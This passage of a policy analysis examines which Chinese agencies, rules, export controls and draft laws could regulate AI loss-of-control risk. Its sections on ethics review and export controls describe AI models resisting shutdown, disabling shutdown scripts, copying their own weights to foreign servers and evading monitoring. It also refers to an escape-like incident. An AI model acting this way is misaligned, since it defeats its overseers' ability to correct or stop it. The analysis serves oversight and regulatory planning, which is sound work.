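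The agent convention of 4 November 2026 has the widest backing from industry but is vague about control. A research institute under the industry ministry led the effort, and the founders included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Two are closest to control risk: systems for verifying agents and better internal oversight of autonomous algorithms. Others promote links between different companies' agents, wider use in manufacturing and commerce, and broad access to the technology. Like the official Opinions on agents from May, the convention combines safety with expansion, and connecting more agents could make a loss of control harder to contain. The founders accept oversight by industry associations and the public, but the measures include no test for resistance to shutdown and no duty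 to report an escape.

### Separating the effect of regulation

The most direct evidence that Chinese rules influence safety work is what testers choose to measure. AI Safety in China reports that the same research institute compared Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks in November 2025. The institute found that they used similar methods, but Chinese tests focused more on compliance with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign tests emphasised frontier risks and malicious intentions. This difference is what one would expect if companies and test designers followed the filing requirements.

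But strong content controls do not necessarily protect well against misuse. In the institute's tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and the models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced prompt attacks. If Chinese models handle banned political content well but hacking requests badly, Concordia's comparison of misuse with control will understate the effect of the content rules.

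A proper comparison would measure the gap between refusal and control scores in both countries. If, for example, Chinese models averaged 80 on refusing harmful requests and 50 on control tests, while American models averaged 90 and 60, the Chinese models would be worse at both, but the gap would be 30 points in each country and Chinese content rules would explain none of it. Even a wider gap in China could have other causes, such as smaller safety budgets or customers who notice an offensive answer sooner than an agent's hidden shortcut.

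Chinese researchers are also paying more attention to loss-of-control risk, though no binding rule requires them to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests models for deception and for AI research that escapes human control. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The research groups are mostly at universities, so the increase is weaker evidence of companies' priorities.

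Concordia also has a stake in the subject, because it advises companies and policymakers on AI safety, and a finding that the industry neglects loss of control supports the case for its work. That is no reason to dismiss its results, but much of the evidence on Chinese models comes from Concordia alone. Other testers could repeat most of its work on models with published weights.

Comparing Chinese models from before and after the 2023 measures would not settle the question either. The earlier models were too weak to do much as agents, so a control test would mostly have shown them failing to complete the task. Any difference in the later models' behaviour would reflect several years of technical progress as well as the new rules.

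## Which other agencies could regulate control risk

Several public authorities besides the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) might be able to make a developer fix a model that resists shutdown. Outside testers can show that a model does this, but they cannot require a fix. Each authority's usefulness would depend on what it is allowed to regulate, what triggers its powers, whether it can stop a model's development or use, and what technical staff it has. It would also depend on whether the authority has to promote the AI industry, because officials with growth targets have a reason to hesitate before halting a leading company's project.

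### The industry ministry

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regulates telecommunications and manufacturing, and oversees safety standards for many kinds of machinery. A June 2026 notice from the Standardization Administration of China, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), lists 29 mandatory standards for agencies to write or revise. The ministry is in charge of 21 of them, on products such as saws, air compressors and farm machinery. But the standard on basic security requirements for AI agent applications went to the CAC, under its Party name, and to TC260.

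The ministry will still have some influence on the agent standard, because one of the three bodies drafting it, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, belongs to the ministry. The other two are the telecoms company China Mobile and the national computer emergency response centre. The three bodies have 18 months, the longest schedule on the list, so the standard should be ready around the end of 2027. It will be mandatory for firms within its scope, unlike the current test standard for chatbots. The word "applications" in its title suggests it will cover agents in use, and perhaps not models in training.

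The ministry's main technical asset is its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which led the November 2026 convention on agents. AI Safety in China describes CAICT as central to national AI standards, safety evaluations and companies' safety commitments. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models for faulty code and misuse, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. It needed no legal power to run these tests because anyone can download the models, but it would need such power to test a model that a company kept private.

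The think tank CAICT also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025, based on the severity and likelihood of each risk and the maturity of the technology. By that method, the priority should rise as models begin to resist shutdown in tests.

The industry ministry's weakness is a conflict of interest, since it is responsible for the growth of the industry it would regulate. The CAC and the planning commission also have this conflict to some degree, though less directly, because they and the ministry jointly issued the May 2026 Opinions promoting AI agents.

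### Ethics review before a project starts

In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review, which come closer than the CAC's rules to covering unreleased models. Article 2, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, covers AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. It does not require a public service or any influence on opinion, so it could apply to a model used only by a company's own engineers.

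The head of a project must apply to the company's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the company has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, data and planned tests, assesses the ethical risks and includes an emergency plan. Under the general procedure, at least five committee members review the application, and they normally have 30 days to decide. Their criteria include whether the system would stay reliable in extreme situations, whether users can control it and intervene in its operation, and whether its logs are good enough to trace what happened. They normally review the project again within a year, and can suspend or end it.

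Some projects also need a second review by experts whom local or central authorities select. The industry and science ministries decide which kinds of project are on the list for this review, and listed projects normally have follow-up checks at least every six months. Geopolitechs notes that the general ethics rules of 2023 already required outside review for AI with highly autonomous decision-making. Without amending the measures, the two ministries could add to the list very capable coding agents, or AI that helps to train its successor, so that officials would have a say before such projects started.

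The system is weaker than the regulation of medicines, to which Geopolitechs compares it. A drug company cannot approve its own drug, but here a committee inside the company running the project makes the first decision, and often the only one. The measures require the company to ensure that the committee can work independently, but its members might still have to halt a project on which their employer had spent hundreds of millions of yuan.

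The review criteria also leave out whether a model would resist being shut down, which is the hardest part of control risk. Article 15 does not call for a test of this, so a committee could conclude from the design documents that engineers can switch a model off, even if the model would disable the shutdown script given the chance. The head of the project has to report new risks to the committee but may not know about them, as happened with managers at OpenAI.

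### The science ministry and the planning commission

The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research policy and shares responsibility for ethics review, so it has a good claim to regulate AI before release. But it lost control of research funds in the 2023 reorganisation, and companies pay for most large models themselves, so it cannot easily stop a project by withdrawing funding. It is also responsible for promoting research.

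The planning commission could regulate computing power instead of models. Training a large model takes thousands of processors. The commission and its local offices already approve or record large investment projects and review their energy use, so they could approve a new computing cluster on condition that its operator monitors large training runs or rents capacity only to developers that have tested their models. This would affect private developers early on but do less about existing clusters. A trained model can also run on far less hardware than it took to train.

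The commission has already intervened in an AI company's affairs, though for reasons unrelated to whether its agent was safe. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), a news digest, describes the commission's decision on Manus, an AI agent whose Chinese developers had moved their headquarters to Singapore. The commission found that the core technology came from China, that the product processed huge amounts of user data, and that the company had not fully separated from its Chinese affiliates. It relied on rules about foreign investment, technology exports and data exports. The case suggests that the commission interprets its powers broadly when it considers a technology important.

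The commission may find it harder to slow AI down than any other candidate would, because it is responsible for economic growth and rapid adoption of AI is a State Council target.

### Police and state security

The Ministry of Public Security runs China's graded protection system for computer networks. Organisations sort their networks into five levels by the harm that damage or data theft would cause. They file networks at level two or above with the police, and those at level three or above need regular tests by an approved assessor. The system also covers private networks, so the police may already have a file on the network where a developer trains its models.

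That file describes the network, not the model. The levels are also designed for attacks from outside, so a training cluster with no customers and little personal data might receive a low level even if the model running on it could break into other companies' systems. The ministry could correct this by having developers also grade a network by the harm AI systems on it could do elsewhere, but it would still need people who could judge whether those grades were right.

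The police are better placed to act after an incident. They can seize computers and question staff, and their forensic specialists can reconstruct an intrusion from logs. But if a model resists shutdown inside a company's own network, probably no one has committed a crime, and even after a break-in the police may have no suspect who intended it. The Ministry of Public Security has no general duty to promote the AI industry, although the police use AI heavily for surveillance.

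The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has also taken a public interest in AI. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay in September 2026 on six main risks. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that one of them was a threat to the security of China's political regime. Rao adds that Beijing was warning about risks to political, economic and social stability while dismissing American calls to slow AI development.

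The Ministry of State Security could investigate a foreign government's theft of a model's weights, and few Chinese companies would refuse it access. However, its focus on regime security is closer to the CAC's traditional concern with public opinion than to control risk. Its secrecy is also a problem, because other developers need to learn how a model escaped to prevent another escape. The ministry would be more useful for protecting weights and passing on warnings than for setting tests.

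### The market regulator

The State Administration for Market Regulation oversees product quality, competition and national standards. It can order companies to recall defective consumer products, and carmakers already carry out some recalls by remote software update. A recall could work similarly for an AI service that a company runs on its own servers, but not for published weights or a model that has never been on the market.

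Standards give the regulator more influence. A mandatory standard could require a shutdown method that the AI system cannot alter. The regulator also has inspectors throughout the country and less of a conflict with industrial policy than the ministries for industry and planning. But it has left the technical content of the agent standard to the CAC and TC260, and its inspectors are more used to checking finished products than models in training.

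### The AI safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and CAICT.

The association can bring together some of China's best AI safety researchers, compare their test methods and work with foreign institutes. It has no legal power to demand a model, fine a developer or stop a training run. Some of its members also develop models, so they might have to test the work of competitors or partners.

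The association could still be useful without legal power. METR has no legal power either, but it learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI gave it access. A Chinese regulator could appoint the association or its members as outside evaluators and require companies to give them access. The association would supply expertise, and the regulator would decide what to do about the results.

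### Export controls on powerful models

The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) has come closest to a system-level rule, one that depends on what a model is, regardless of who uses it. On 16 October 2026, it published a proposal with the science ministry that would control exports but set no safety requirements.

In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology propose adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* shows that the July 2025 revision added battery manufacturing.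 The catalogue is therefore mainly a tool of trade policy.

The ministries would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 across AI, biomedicine and photovoltaics. One proposed ban covers AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while exporting AI that helps find software flaws would require a licence. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports that the bans include models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive data category. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mentions agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence and core government work.

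#### The thresholds

The draft thresholds for model weights are reportedly 10^26 operations of training compute and 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). A third test appears to concern performance, since DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets as top-ranked models.

The compute and parameter tests can give different answers. A common estimate of training compute is:

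operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training data

Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which is a word or part of a word. For example, training a model that has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token takes about 9 × 10^24 operations on 30 trillion tokens. This model reaches the parameter threshold but only 9 per cent of the compute threshold. Training a model that uses all of its 500 billion parameters for each token takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 40 trillion tokens. This second model passes the compute threshold with a quarter of the parameters.

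Both of these models would be covered if meeting one test is enough, but neither would be if a model has to meet every test. California's 2025 law uses the same figure of 10^26 operations to define "frontier" models, and attaches safety duties to them. A Chinese safety regulator could borrow the export thresholds, but it would also need a test for smaller models that are good at acting on their own.

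#### What would need a licence

On the day of the announcement, a commerce ministry spokesperson told reporters that the main question was whether restricted technology moved from China to another country. The table shows how this would apply to a model in the restricted category.

| What the company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence |
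| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence, normally issued on application |
| Offers it abroad through a programming interface, website or app | Not covered |
| Runs a light version on users' own devices | Not covered |

The proposal also excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The final catalogue could therefore affect a private sale of weights more than their open publication. This is reasonable if the aim is to help Chinese open-source models spread, but it does little to reduce control risk.

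The draft is milder than some options officials had discussed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026, led by the commerce ministry and involving the planning commission and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

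#### The duty already in force

Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, and this duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases. The duty also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October.

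Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They report the sender, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's explanation mentions a safety test. Officials might learn from a registration that a very large model exists, but not whether it has ever tried to bypass its safeguards.

Comments on the proposal closed on 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and the ministries do not appear to have published a result or a final catalogue by early December. The licensing rules for the new items are therefore still a draft, but the registration duty is final.

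#### Why export control is not safety control

The spokesperson said one purpose of the changes was to keep AI "under human control", and spoke of risks from both the spread of AI technology and loss of control. But the examples were of misuse, in which hostile groups could use malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the proposal to China's competition with the United States, although the spokesperson said it was not aimed at any country.

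A developer that trains a model above every threshold and uses it only in Beijing exports nothing, so it needs no licence and does not have to register. Suppose the model then copies its own weights to a server in Singapore. The weights have left China, but the company has not sold or licensed anything or changed owners, so none of the three named cases applies. A duty to register before exporting is also of little use when the company does not know the export is happening.

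Export controls could affect control risk as a by-product of trade policy. They could help if they led companies to guard their weights more carefully, since barriers against theft can also stop a model from copying itself. But they could also make it harder for outside testers abroad to get the access to Chinese models that they need.

### The national AI law

A national law could fill gaps in the agencies' powers, including the exemption for private models. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023. AI Safety in China reports that the legislature's later plans were vaguer, and concludes that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent. The legislature's work plans still include the subject, but there is no official draft.

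Legal scholars have written two drafts of their own. A group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a "model law" in August 2023. It proposed a national AI authority and a "negative list" of high-risk AI that companies would need a permit to develop or provide. Because the permit would cover development, the authority could refuse a project before a company trained the model.

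The other draft came in March 2024 from a group that included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. It proposed extra duties for "critical AI", which included foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use, so a large model could qualify even if it had few users. Neither draft has legal force, and officials would have to decide what went on the list or how high the thresholds should be.

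In late 2025 Zhou went further in an essay that AI Safety in China summarises. He criticised China's rules as fragmented, poorly coordinated and unclear about who has authority. He wanted a law covering AI from design and training to retirement, followed by a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. He cited scientists' warnings that superintelligent AI could threaten human survival.

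Zhou's safety valve would give the government a power that no agency clearly has now. The Cybersecurity Law lets the government, with the State Council's approval, temporarily limit network communications in a particular area during a major public-security emergency. Such limits could cut a data centre off from the internet, but the law was not written to stop a company from training a model.

The main argument against the safety valve is that officials could abuse it, for example to punish a company that had fallen out of favour. Zhou accepts this danger and wants strict conditions on when the safety valve can be used. A practical problem is that the State Council could act in time only if some agency was already watching the developer and could recognise an emergency, so the power to suspend would have to come with a duty to report. Zhou also acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree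 on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

### Three ways to assign the task

The simplest choice would be to widen the CAC's mandate. The agency already runs the filing system, receives reports of cybersecurity incidents and is in charge of the mandatory agent standard. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending dangerous experiments. AI Safety in China suggested that the proposal might influence the CAC, but found that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

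Giving the CAC a wider mandate would have drawbacks. The agency would need new powers over private developers and many more technical staff. It would also have to divide its attention between control risk and online content, and content scandals are far more visible than a model's attempt to avoid monitoring, which only a few engineers may know about. Companies might be reluctant to report near misses to an agency that can take their public products offline.

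Sharing the regulation of control risk among agencies would make better use of their existing skills. CAICT and the safety association could test models, the police could investigate intrusions, and the planning commission could supply information on large computing clusters. The CAC would still handle filings and incident reports. China often regulates AI through joint documents, such as the ethics review measures, which ten agencies issued.

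If several agencies shared responsibility for control risk, each could have part of the information without any of them being responsible for acting. An incident like the Hugging Face attack can develop within days, and five Chinese agencies could easily spend that long deciding which of them should handle it. One agency would therefore need the authority to order a pause at once, and the others could review the decision afterwards. The State Council could set this out in a regulation, which would also avoid doubts about whether a ministry's own rule can bind private developers.

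A new body could hire specialists and concentrate on dangerous AI. It would have no duty to promote the industry or police the internet, so it is the best answer to the conflict of interest. But it would take time to set up and would have to compete with companies for a small number of experts. It might also be too weak at first, as the CAC was. Without strong political support, it could have excellent testers and still fail to stop a company that the planning commission regarded as a national champion.

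A shared arrangement led by the CAC seems the most likely of the three for the next few years, because it is closest to what the agencies already do. It could reduce control risk considerably if the CAC had access to private models and the power to pause them. Without those powers, it would mostly result in more agencies signing the rules for public services. A separate testing body could come later, or grow out of the safety association.

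The table compares the candidates' present powers. The entries on staff are rough judgements, since the agencies publish little about their AI expertise.

| Candidate | What it may regulate | What triggers its power | Can it stop development or use? | Technical staff | Conflict with promoting industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry | Telecoms, industrial standards, AI ethics review | Product type; ethical risk of a project | Ethics committees can suspend projects | Strong, mainly at CAICT | High |
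| Science ministry | Research policy and ethics | Ethical risk of a project | Mostly through ethics review | Access to academic experts | High |
| Planning commission | Large investments, including computing clusters | New project or foreign investment | Can block some projects, but not for AI safety | Limited in AI safety | High |
| Public security ministry | Network protection and computer crime | Network's grade; suspected crime | Can seize computers in an investigation | Strong in forensics | Low |
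| State security ministry | Espionage and threats to national security | Suspected threat | Probably, in a security case | Unknown | Low |
| Market regulator | Product quality and standards | Product on the market; defect | Can order recalls | Strong in product testing | Moderate |
| Commerce ministry | Technology exports | Transfer abroad | Can block exports, not use in China | Relies on other bodies | Moderate |
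| AI safety association | Nothing | Company's consent | No | Strong, through its members | Some members build models |
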